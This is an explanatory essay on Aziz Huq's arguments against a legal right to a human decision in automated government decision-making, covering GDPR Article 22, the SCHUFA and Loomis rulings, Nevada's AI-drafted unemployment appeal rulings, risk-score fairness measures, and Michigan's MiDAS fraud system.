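# Aziz Huq on government by algorithm and by human officials

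## The government decisions in dispute and the machines Huq had in mind

Governments use software to help decide who receives welfare benefits, who waits for trial in jail and who leaves prison on parole. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks whether it matters if a machine makes such decisions instead of a human official. Huq argues that human judgment should not be presumed better, and that the law should improve whole systems. Huq therefore doubts the value of a "right to a human decision", a legal entitlement to have a human make or review a decision that a machine would otherwise make.

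Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, also American law professors, give individual process and human judgment more weight. Citron proposed "technological due process", which would adapt notice, hearings and public rule-making to automated government decisions. Pasquale wrote *The Black Box Society* (2015), about secret algorithms in finance and information. Together they wrote *The Scored Society* (2014), which called for oversight of automated scoring.

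Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) describes one case in which a person caught a machine's error and another in which people did worse than a machine. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, and she missed out on federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one person looked into it. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city dropped the tool in 2018 and let people choose where to look, and their hit rate was far lower.

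### How the software sorts people

Most of the tools in this debate use supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled past cases to sort new cases into categories chosen in advance. Suppose a welfare agency wants to find fraudulent claims. It gathers several years of closed claims that investigators have marked "fraud" or "not fraud". The software searches for a rule that connects the recorded facts of a claim (x) with its label (y), and the agency runs that rule, f(x), on new claims. The rule captures only correlation, so if past fraudulent claims tended to come from recently opened bank accounts, the software will count a new account against a claimant, whatever the reason for the pattern.

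Suppose 10,000 new claims arrive and 200 of them are fraudulent. The software flags 300 claims, of which 150 are fraudulent. The other 150 are honest claims and are false positives, cases wrongly placed in the category the agency is looking for. The 50 frauds the software missed are false negatives, cases wrongly left out of that category. The software has sorted 98 percent of the claims correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would also score 98 percent. Somebody has to decide how many honest claimants the agency may trouble to catch one more fraud, because the answer cannot be calculated from the data.

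The rule can take many forms. A neural network passes the facts of a case through layers of simple connected calculations and adjusts the strength of the connections as it learns. A "random forest" builds thousands of decision trees, each from a random sample of the past cases, and uses the answer that most of the trees give. Huq considers both closer to ordinary statistical regression than to anything in the human brain.

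### The right to a human decision in European and American law

European law has recognised something like this right since 1978. A French statute that year barred courts from basing a decision assessing human conduct on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality, and a second clause applied the same rule to administrative decisions. In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive required every member state to create a similar right against decisions based solely on automated evaluation. Neither measure had much practical effect. Huq could identify only one court decision on the directive's rule, a German ruling that it did not cover credit scoring.

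The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, binds companies and public bodies directly, and violations can bring heavy fines. Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR does not apply to criminal and security investigations, so it matters much more for welfare than for bail or parole.

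Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Official guidance from 2018 put a decision outside the article if a human reviewed it in a "meaningful" way, and the GDPR gives no test for the quality of that review. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this exception in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the score to lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender relies heavily on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. A bank therefore can no longer avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee follow the score. The court also treated the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

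The European Commission wants to loosen the rule through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it unveiled in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states pushed back, and their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi. According to an April note titled *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the next draft kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but relaxed the contract exception by letting a solely automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it.

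None of this is law yet. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that talks cannot start until the European Parliament has one too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, gave February as the expected date. As of December 2026, Article 22 keeps its original wording and the SCHUFA ruling still applies. However, Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examined the purposes that people have claimed for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concluded that it has "failed on all counts".

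American law has no counterpart to Article 22, though Huq finds traces of one in the right to a jury trial and in the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires notice and some kind of hearing. The closest case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had used a risk score from a program called COMPAS in sentencing. The defendant objected that he had little chance to examine how the program worked and that the score rested on data about groups. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

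The defendant lost. The court reasoned that the program used only public data and the defendant's own answers, which the defendant could dispute or explain. But it also held that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge may consider the score but needs other grounds for the sentence. Huq takes the ruling to exclude fully automated bail decisions too, which is a reasonable inference, but *Loomis* was about sentencing.

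### Where Huq would let machines decide

Huq bases the limits of machine decisions on what the technology can do. A machine is a plausible decision-maker when the state faces the same kind of question in high volume, has enough records of past cases to learn from, and needs to predict something it can measure. Welfare determinations, hiring, and the predictions used in bail and sentencing meet these conditions, but most of what happens at a civil or criminal trial does not. If no good measure of job performance exists, an employer should abandon machine evaluation of its staff.

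Huq also saw no suggestion in the research of 2020 that machine learning could answer ethical questions, or settle the political questions of who gets what and who belongs. Questions of cause are nearly as hard. Huq's example is a study of hip replacements in which researchers used machine learning to predict which eligible patients would live long enough to benefit. The tool could not estimate how much the operation would improve a given patient's life, which a hospital needs to know to decide who goes first. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it could predict which claimants will still be out of work in a year but wanted to know whom a training course would help.

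At the time, these limits described actual practice fairly well. American police forces used the tools to decide where to send officers, courts used them for bail, the tax authority used them to predict fraud, and a handful of states had begun to sort welfare recipients with them. But such limits last only as long as the technical facts they depend on. Huq partly acknowledged this when he wrote that machines "cannot (yet?)" resolve the questions of value that make up politics.

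### Why the claimed right must concern timing

Huq doubts that any decisions rest solely on automated processing, although Article 22 assumes that some do. Engineers choose the type of model, its structure and the data, which other people produced. Arrest records, for instance, carry the assumptions of the officers who made the arrests. People also write the labels, tune the results and maintain the equipment. In the welfare example, investigators had decided what counts as fraud long before the claimant encountered the software.

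A right to some human involvement would therefore be empty, since every system already involves humans. The claimant lacks a person who looks at the individual case after the machine has classified it. Huq concludes that the right has content only as a demand for human judgment at that point, which lawyers call "ex post" review, and proposes to read Article 22 the same way. Huq concedes that an engineer's work on the system years earlier is "cold comfort" to the person it classifies. Huq leaves open whether the reviewer must reconsider the merits or only check that the procedure was followed.

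The argument refutes the literal reading of "solely", but the timing of human involvement is a weak test on its own, because an official can step in at the right moment and still sign whatever the machine has produced. *Loomis* and the SCHUFA ruling both address this problem, since each depends on how heavily the final decision-maker relies on the score.

### Nevada's drafted rulings

The machines in Huq's article put people into categories. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text, can also write a decision with reasons. Nevada's employment department has bought a system from Google to write such decisions in appeals over unemployment benefits. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the plan as the first of its kind in the country.

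In an appeal, a state employee known as a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written decision within 30 days. Under the new process, the tool reviews the hearing record and documents, checks them against state law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals*, 2026). A referee who disagrees revises the draft, and the department investigates the discrepancy (AUSPUBLAW, *Reason giving without reasoners*, 2025). The Nevada Independent's opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* reports that the department has since rolled out the tool and that claimants cannot opt out.

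The department turned to the technology because of a pandemic backlog that has since subsided. Its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, explained in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the work needs specialists who know both state and federal law, and that the state had a limited number of them. In a description published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, Nevada also promised that the law would be applied more consistently and that referees would have more time for difficult analysis.

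The tool may not save time on every appeal. Officials told The Nevada Independent that it can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person working alone takes from ten minutes to several hours. Human review of the tool's ruling then adds ten to thirty minutes. On those figures, a complicated appeal goes much faster, but a simple one may take longer than before unless referees hurry the review.

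Problems with accuracy delayed the launch. The contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct 90 percent of the time, and the department wants to do somewhat better. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, says staff have fixed both faults. At 90 percent, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would still be wrong, and those claimants would depend on a referee to notice the error.

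Huq's limits apply somewhat differently to such a system. High volume is still a good reason to automate, because building and checking a tool costs money (Nevada's costs $2.6 million). But a language model already has general training, so it can draft a ruling without first learning from thousands of labelled rulings by the same agency. The agency now needs its past cases mainly for testing, which is how Nevada used them.

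The demand for a measurable target is more convincing, as Nevada shows. A bail tool predicts whether an event, such as a missed court date, will happen, but no later event shows whether a ruling on a benefits appeal was right. Nevada's 90 percent figure measures agreement with its own staff, so if referees share a mistaken reading of the law, a tool that repeats it will score well.

Huq's exclusion of causal questions also still holds for predictions about policy. A more capable model can suggest better assumptions for estimating what a training course would achieve, but the estimate will still require assumptions or experiments.

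The ethical limit is now the hardest to defend, at least in the form Huq gave it. Unemployment appeals often require judgments of value as well as fact, such as whether a worker's conduct amounted to misconduct or whether someone had good cause to quit. A language model will readily produce an answer and an argument for it. Huq wrote before governments had such tools. The article's closest comment concerns software that forecast the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Huq replied that predicting a judgment is "quite distinct" from ethically informed judging, and doubted that "machine judges" could handle hard cases. The distinction is still a good one, but it can no longer rest on what machines are unable to write. Anyone who wants to keep machines out of such cases now has to argue that they should not have the authority to decide, which is the sort of argument from principle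 that Huq's technical limits were meant to avoid.

On Huq's account of timing, Nevada's claimants already have what a right to a human decision would give them, because a referee considers each draft before it takes effect. State senator Skip Daly worries that this review will grow lax: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, judged the Google platform itself secure but also told The Nevada Independent that reviewers could trust the machine's decision too much.

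## Huq's argument that human judgment deserves no presumption

A general right to a human decision requires a general reason to prefer human decision-makers. Huq considers four: that people decide more accurately, that the person affected should be able to take part, that the state owes everyone a reasoned and individual decision, and that machine decisions harm society more widely. He thinks none of them justifies the right. Before discussing them, he addresses the common belief that machine decisions are harder to understand than human ones.

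### Whether machines are harder to understand than people

Part of the complaint is that companies often refuse to disclose how their software works. Huq replies that employers also use contracts, such as non-compete clauses, to stop their staff's technical knowledge from spreading. The comparison is loose, because a non-compete clause doesn't prevent a defendant from learning why a judge refused bail.

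Complexity is a more serious problem. A neural network's rule comes from many small adjustments, and reading the code reveals little about how the network will behave. But engineers can choose a simpler model, build a simplified copy of a complicated one, or keep a tamper-evident record of what the system did. They can also change one fact in a case and run it again to see whether the result changes.

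People, like algorithms, are hard to understand. Scientists have no agreed theory of how the brain produces thought, and people often cannot explain how they reached a conclusion. They deal with one another by guessing what others believe and want, which works well enough for most purposes. An official can give reasons after making a decision, but those reasons may be insincere. Courts need elaborate rules to evaluate human testimony. Huq concludes that neither human nor algorithmic decisions are systematically more opaque, although one may be in a particular case.

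This argument is convincing for an auditor with full access to the system, who can rerun a case with only the defendant's age changed. Nobody can run that test on a judge, who would remember the first hearing. The argument is less convincing for a claimant, who can question an official and understand the answer without special tools.

### Accuracy across a population

The US Supreme Court has said that due process exists to reduce the risk of mistakes, but it has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct result, even in death penalty cases. The Constitution requires a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases. By that standard, accuracy would support a right to a human decision if people made fewer errors overall than machines. Huq thinks machines usually make fewer errors in the tasks that both can do.

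Huq cites research on bail, though he doubts that courts with better predictions would necessarily jail people less often or more wisely. He also cites a study that forecast domestic violence. *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) used data on more than 28,000 cases from one large American metropolitan area. At an arraignment, a magistrate reads the charges and decides, often quickly and with little information, whether to release the person until the next court date. The researchers trained random forests on some of the cases and tested them on others. The models used age, criminal record and similar facts to predict whether police would arrest the person for domestic violence within two years, and whether the offence would involve an injury.

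About 20 percent of the people magistrates released were arrested for domestic violence again in that period. When the software predicted no new arrest, it was right about 90 percent of the time, so if magistrates had released only the people it rated as safe, the rate would have been about 10 percent. That 10 percent is a projection, and PhillyVoice's *Machine learning algorithm used to predict repeat offenders* noted that no court had used the program for a real decision. Berk and colleagues meant the program to supplement the magistrate's judgment.

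The projection also leaves out the people whom the court would detain. A court could eliminate rearrests by jailing everyone. Berk and colleagues set the software to rate people as safe only on strong evidence, because many people consider a brutal attack far worse than an unnecessary detention. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detaining more people who would have done no harm. To confirm the benefit, a court would have to use the forecasts and count both new arrests and needless detentions. The study is good evidence that software can find useful patterns in criminal records, but it does not establish that machine decisions would be better overall.

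Errors may also fall more heavily on one racial group. Researchers studying bail tools have proved that the usual measures of false positives generally cannot all be equal across groups. Huq treats this as a serious problem of equality, but points out that human decisions can distribute errors just as unfairly and may produce more of them.

### Participation and dignity

Some people value taking part in a decision even when doing so cannot change the result. American law seems to recognise this interest when it lets criminal defendants represent themselves, but Huq thinks the law mainly protects their freedom to choose who acts for them, since most defendants speak through a lawyer. Those who do represent themselves must still follow formal procedures that they may barely understand.

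Huq also does not accept that a human decision is always more dignified. A welfare claimant may have to describe personal failings to a powerful stranger, who may be hurried or hostile. A machine might spare the claimant that embarrassment. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. But people choose to use a therapy app, whereas a benefits agency can cut off their income, so someone who feels comfortable with the app may still feel humiliated by the agency.

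A person might also want a human reviewer because they hope for mercy. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right.

Huq is less sure how to answer the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who connects the law's moral claim to obedience with citizens' participation as responsible equals. In a footnote, Huq admits that he may not have "a complete response" because he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate. He is just not persuaded that legitimacy requires personal involvement. Anyone who starts from Allan's view therefore has little reason to give it up, and evidence about error rates would not settle the disagreement.

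### Catherine Taylor and the chance to give reasons

Participation can also change the result, because the person affected may have information that the machine lacks. The case of Catherine Taylor, the wrongly flagged housing applicant, matters for this reason. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the data scientist Cathy O'Neil credited "one conscientious human being" with finding the mistake. Huq accepts that the case is troubling and adds that agencies may have financial reasons not to correct bad records.

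Huq replies that a mistake alone does not establish a legal or moral wrong. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so society accepts some wrongful convictions. For Huq, the important question is whether a flawed system classified Taylor. If it did, the agency should fix the data or the software, which would help everyone affected by the same fault. Reviewing cases one at a time uses resources and may delay that repair.

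The comparison with criminal trials does not fully support Huq's argument. A standard of proof allows for errors that nobody has identified, but it does not require a court to ignore a particular error once someone has pointed it out. Taylor also needed housing before the agency could redesign anything. Huq does accept that individual reviews may help reveal faults in the system.

He also argues that new facts will often be irrelevant. The law may list in advance what counts towards a benefit, and even a vague standard can become a set of fixed rules after thousands of decisions. A claimant who raises something outside the list would gain nothing from a human reviewer. That may be true, but it is still just as important to get the listed facts right. Taylor only needed the agency to apply the existing rules to correct information.

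### When review does more harm than good

Huq's stronger argument is that human review may create more errors than it removes. He borrows the legal scholar Adam Samaha's term "undue process", meaning procedure that does more harm than good. The danger is easy to miss because stories like Taylor's involve only people who deserved to win. Other claimants will appeal against correct decisions, and reviewers will sometimes wrongly overturn them.

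Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine denies benefits to 2,000 people, 200 of whom are eligible. Everyone appeals. The reviewer reverses 70 percent of the wrong denials, which removes 140 errors, but also reverses 10 percent of the 1,800 correct ones, which adds 180. The total number of errors rises from 200 to 240, even though the reviewer decides 90 percent of the ineligible claimants' appeals correctly.

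| Invented example | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Reviewer reverses 10% of right denials | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Reviewer reverses 5% of right denials | 60 | 90 | 150 |

If the reviewer reverses only 5 percent of the correct denials, review removes 50 more errors than it adds. Review breaks even at just under 8 percent.

The answer also depends on how much each kind of error matters. A wrongful denial may leave a family without rent money, while a wrongful grant costs the public some of its budget. If a wrongful denial counts twice as much as a wrongful grant, the harm without review is 400 units. The less careful reviewer reduces it to 300, with 120 from the remaining wrongful denials and 180 from the wrongful grants. Review is then worthwhile, even though it increases the total number of errors. Huq is right that wrongful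 grants do harm, since the money could have gone to someone in need and a mistaken release on bail may lead to a violent crime. But he gives no reason to give them the same weight as wrongful denials, and in the welfare case many people would not.

The result also depends on who appeals. If all the wrongly denied claimants appealed but only half of the others did, even the less careful reviewer would remove 140 errors and add 90. Huq expects appeals to track the merits much less closely than that, because wealth, education and social class may predict an appeal better than the merits do. He also considers letting only people near the machine's cut-off appeal, but doubts that a reviewer could reliably tell honest claimants from dishonest ones even then.

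### Sentencing after *Booker*

Huq cites American federal sentencing as evidence that human discretion does harm. The sentencing guidelines use the facts of an offence and the offender's record to recommend a range of months in prison, and he treats them as a very simple algorithm. Judges generally had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Two decisions in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, gave judges more freedom.

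Yang (2014), *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, studied almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges had doubled. The study relied on courthouses that assign cases at random, so each judge should receive a similar mix. An earlier version, Yang (2013), found that before *Booker*, a defendant assigned to a harsh judge (one standard deviation above the average) served 2.6 months longer than one assigned to an average judge. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months.

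Later research confirms that the differences lasted. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019), which writes the guidelines, compared judges within 30 cities. In 25 of them, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges grew from the period just after *Booker* to the most recent period studied, although the growth slowed after 2011. The differences also vary by courthouse. TRAC, a research centre that collects federal court data, compared 159 courthouses in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, using cases from 2016 onwards. Judges' median sentences differed by more than 60 months in five courthouses and did not differ in seven.

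Huq's claim that racial disparities also rose is much less secure. He relied on *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015), which found that black defendants received sentences two months longer than those of comparable white defendants after *Booker*. The Sentencing Commission had reported a far larger increase. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) objected that many such studies examine only sentencing and so miss disparities that arise earlier in charging and plea bargaining. They found no evidence that racial disparity had increased since *Booker*. In *Did Booker Increase Disparity?*, Starr (2024) again called the evidence for an increase unpersuasive.

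*The Declining Significance of Race in Criminal Sentencing* (Light 2021) reports that the average difference between black and white defendants' federal sentences fell from nearly three years in 2009 to less than six months in 2018, and disappeared for drug offenders. Judges had discretion throughout that period, so discretion does not inevitably widen the gap. The averages cannot show why the gap narrowed, because the kinds of cases reaching court and the laws that apply to them may also have changed.

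Even the secure finding supports a narrower conclusion than Huq draws. If like cases deserve like punishment, and two judges give identical offenders three years and five years, at least one sentence is wrong. But a mandatory rule that gave both eight years might be worse than either sentence. Consistency is only part of accuracy, and Huq acknowledges in a footnote that disparity alone does not prove a system flawed. The change also involved more than human review, because Yang found that prosecutors were probably an important source of disparity. They seemed to decide whether to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences partly based on which judge had the case.

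### Officers who overrule risk scores

Research on probation officers bears more directly on Huq's question. The officers start with a statistical estimate of how likely someone is to reoffend, and may replace it with their own rating. Researchers can check which rating predicted reoffending better. Huq cites a 2018 study in which the officers' changes made the ratings less accurate overall, and a 2016 study of federal probation officers with a similar result. He also cites a 2005 analysis that pooled many studies of sex offenders and found that statistical predictions were the most accurate available. He does not report how large the differences in accuracy were.

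He goes too far when he concludes from these studies that human review "seems generally to increase net error rates". They show that officers are bad at using their own impressions to improve a forecast. Finding false information in a background check is quite a different task, and the officers' record is little evidence of how well reviewers would do it. Later trials of human oversight have tested the broader claim more directly.

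### Reasons and individual treatment

The state arguably owes people a reasoned decision even when the reasons would not change the result. Huq answers that the state often gives no reasons. The Supreme Court declines to hear cases without explanation, trial judges reject objections in a word, and legislatures change people's lives without justifying each clause. He also argues that machine decisions have reasons, which designers supply when they choose the goal, the data and the model. Fixing the reasons in advance makes it harder for an official to invent a reason later.

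These are reasons for the general rule, but a claimant who loses a benefit usually wants to know which fact led to the decision and whether that fact is true. Huq notes that engineers can design systems to give explanations, which would help more than pointing to the designers' intentions.

A related objection is that machines judge people by what others like them have done. Huq replies that good human judgment also relies on generalisations, and that a machine can take individual evidence into account. Nevada's system for drafting benefit rulings supports his second point, because it works from the record of the claimant's own hearing.

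He finds one version of the objection more persuasive, and illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, relies on those odds to conclude that the screen is blue. A friend believes it is blue because she is looking at it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the owner made an unlucky guess, but something has gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. Unlike the owner's evidence, hers normally changes when the screen's color does.

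The difference matters when the state punishes people for what they have done. If the state penalises people because of the group they belong to, obeying the law will not protect them, so the penalty gives them no reason to obey. Huq thinks this cannot support a general right to a human decision, because deterrence is the state's concern and most government tools predict the future.

Both replies are open to question. Law-abiding people have an interest of their own in being able to avoid punishment by obeying the law. And tools that look for welfare or tax fraud are used to establish whether someone has already cheated, even though they are often called predictive. The screensaver example therefore supports a rule that either a human or a machine could apply: an agency may use a statistical flag to open an investigation, but it needs evidence about the particular person before it imposes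 a penalty.

### Automation bias and concentrated power

The last group of arguments concerns effects beyond the individual case. Requiring a person to act makes state power slower and more expensive to use, which may be desirable if the power is dangerous. Huq gives the example of armed drones. If human control led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort, there would be a good case for keeping it. But the same delay in a benefits office could leave people without money.

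Another worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer instead of checking it. In 2020 Huq saw no strong evidence of this bias for machine learning, and he suggested that frequent audits would be a better safeguard than waiting for individuals to complain. The bias would also weaken the right, because a reviewer who trusts the machine too much will approve its mistakes.

Huq takes concentrated power more seriously. Machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing capacity, so it tends to strengthen governments and companies that already have an advantage over ordinary people. But he doubts that individuals could correct the imbalance by each demanding a human decision. American criminal defendants have had extensive procedural rights for half a century, and the state has repeatedly found other ways to keep its advantage. Privacy rights that depend on consent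 have also disappointed, partly because people give up their data for small immediate rewards. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly or share out the gains.

Human decision-makers can also help the law develop. A supervised machine-learning tool needs a fully specified goal, whereas a judge can notice that a rule produces an absurd result in circumstances its drafters never imagined, and can explain how to treat similar cases in future. Huq accepts this as a reason to keep people in some posts, but he denies that it gives every claimant a right to a human decision-maker, because a legislature or another court could also revise the rules.

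## Huq's alternative of regulating whole systems, 2019 to the present

Huq thinks that reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to control bad software. He began to work out an alternative in 2019, a year before he published his argument against the right to a human decision. Over the next three years he moved from a test of racial fairness to a right that courts could enforce, and then to public regulation that relies much less on rights.

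### A test of racial fairness (2019)

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) began with a dispute about COMPAS, the risk-scoring program in the *Loomis* case. COMPAS uses the answers to about 137 questions to score people from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of roughly ten thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which created COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

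Both sides could be right. In an invented example, a court uses a tool on two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate, the share who will reoffend, is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders, and 25 percent of its flags are mistaken.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
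| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Other people flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 25% | 25% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

Northpointe could point out that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, which Huq calls "equally precise coercion", while ProPublica could point out that the tool flags harmless people in group A four times as often as those in the other group. Huq calls equality on that second measure "predictive error equality".

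A little algebra shows why the two measures conflict. Let p be the base rate, c the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and w the share of flags that are mistaken. Correct flags make up pc of the group. They are also 1 − w of all flags, so mistaken flags make up pc × w/(1 − w) of the group. Dividing by the share of people who will not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

F = p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w) × c

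If w and c are the same in both groups, F can be the same only if p is also the same, unless the tool makes no mistaken flags or catches no reoffenders. The court could insist on a rate of 5 percent in group A, which allows 25 mistaken flags. But if a quarter of flags are still mistaken, the tool can flag only 100 people in that group and will catch 75 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 300.

Huq discusses two other measures. "Statistical parity" requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, and a "single threshold" applies the same cut-off score to everyone. These also generally conflict when the groups' risks differ. The tool in the example flags 400 people in group A and 160 in group B. To equalize those numbers, a court would have to treat some people with the same score differently.

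Huq concludes that false positive rates are the wrong thing to equalise. Officials cannot know in advance which predictions will prove false, and American law already tolerates many mistaken police stops and detentions. Above all, detention can harm a person's family and neighbourhood even when the prediction was correct. This last argument is the most convincing. The first is weak, because an auditor can count the false positives later and judge the tool by them.

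Huq would instead ask whether a tool's harms to a disadvantaged racial group outweigh the group's gains in safety. If they do, the tool deepens "racial stratification", the ranking of racial groups in society. A tool can raise this concern even if it does not use race. Chicago's police ranked people by their risk of involvement in a shooting, using eight facts, none of them race or gender. Critics soon objected that the resulting police attention fell disproportionately on African American men.

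The test can require different thresholds for different groups. If an offence does 100 units of harm and detaining a suspect does 10, detention breaks even when the risk of an offence is 10 percent. If detention also does 5 units of harm to the suspect's family and neighbours, the break-even risk is 15 percent. Huq argues that this wider harm falls more heavily on black communities, where one child in four has a parent sent to prison. He assumes that most crime occurs within racial groups, so the same community gets most of the benefit of detention and suffers most of the harm. For less serious offences, he would therefore require a higher risk before the state detains a black suspect.

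For serious violent crime, Huq would keep a single threshold because the wider harms of detention are "rounding errors" beside the harm of a murder. This exception is doubtful. If the offence does 1,000 units of harm, counting the family's loss raises the break-even risk from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. Serious violence is rare, so many suspects may fall between those two figures. Detaining someone with a 1 percent risk prevents only 10 units of expected harm, and the 5 units of harm to the family are half that.

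The test also faces legal and practical obstacles. Courts would apply their strictest review to a rule with separate racial thresholds, and Huq expected such a rule to be in "serious constitutional jeopardy". Existing risk tools estimate the benefits of detention but not its costs, so governments would have to collect much new data. Huq thought the courts were unlikely to reform the constitutional law of racial equality, and he addressed his advice to software designers, local officials and state legislators.

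### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision (2020)

A year later, Huq gave the courts a larger role. At the end of his case against the right to a human decision, he proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. Statisticians call a risk score calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 30 percent go on to reoffend. Northpointe defended COMPAS in roughly these terms. Huq's standard is wider. It requires the decision to rest on sound data, meet industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. A statistically accurate score could still fail his standard if the agency had no right to the data behind it.

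Huq still judged a tool by its overall performance, but racial equality was now one of several requirements. In *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, Huq (2020) then considered how American law could protect these values. The existing rules and ways of enforcing them had developed to deal with human conduct. He proposed to "recalibrate" due process and equality and to "retool" privacy.

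Due process is probably the easiest to adapt, since the Supreme Court already judges a procedure by its errors across all cases. Privacy may need more change because much of American privacy law concerns searches and the collection of information, while machine learning may let an agency infer people's hidden beliefs and likely behaviour from records it already holds.

Huq changed his position on equality. In 2019 he called it a mistake to "contort constitutional doctrine" to deal with these tools, but he later wanted to adapt constitutional norms of equality to them. The two positions are consistent if he was first predicting what judges would do and later proposing what the law should be. But his earlier doubts still apply, because a right to equal treatment would give little protection if judges interpret equality in the way he criticised.

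The article's main argument about enforcement is that individual lawsuits are poorly suited to correcting design errors. In the invented example, a harmless person in group A whom the tool flags cannot know that it makes this mistake four times as often in that group, because finding out requires comparing everyone's results. Correcting one plaintiff's record would also leave the tool unchanged, and changing the tool would affect thousands of people who are not in court.

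*Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* therefore recommends regulation before an agency uses a tool and aggregate litigation afterwards, and treats each as necessary to the other. Aggregate litigation combines many people's claims, as a class action does. Using both makes sense because a regulator can demand tests before anyone is harmed, while a lawsuit can uncover failures that the regulator missed or ignored.

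### How the right differs from an individual appeal (2021)

Huq supports a right to appeal against a machine's decision on the ground that the tool itself is defective, but not on the ground that it got the facts of the case wrong. He explained this distinction most clearly in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* (2021), an essay for general readers in Psyche. It resolves an apparent contradiction in his work, since he proposes a right that courts can enforce while doubting the value of individual rights.

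He would enforce it "via a mandatory audit mechanism or ombudsman, and not via individual lawsuits". An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints. The review would examine whether the tool's design produced a high error rate and whether vulnerable groups suffered more of the errors. The designer would also have to justify the design by comparing it with the best available technology.

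Huq's main example is MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. By 2015 it had labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent, about 85 percent of them wrongly. The state imposed large penalties for fraud, and the unemployment agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million.

An audit could have exposed this failure quickly. If 85 percent of the labels were false, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 mistakes. But the agency was making money from the errors and had little reason to look for them, so the auditor would have needed to be independent of the agency and have the power to make it stop.

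MiDAS also complicates Huq's case against human review. When staff worked with the system, about 44 percent of their fraud findings were false, roughly half the rate for the software alone. Huq calls this "not much better than flipping a coin", but the comparison is misleading because most claims are honest. If 2 percent of claims were fraudulent, about 98 percent of those an official picked by coin toss would be honest, so the staff did far better than chance. They may have handled easier cases, so the figures do not prove that human involvement reduced errors, but they do not support the view that it adds them.

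Huq's objection to individual review does not rule out the right he proposes, as long as people enforce that right together. The Cornell article combines regulation with aggregate litigation, which removes most of the apparent contradiction. The people a system harmed can sue as a group, and the court can hear evidence about the whole system and order the agency to repair it. A class action may also win them compensation, which an audit alone would not.

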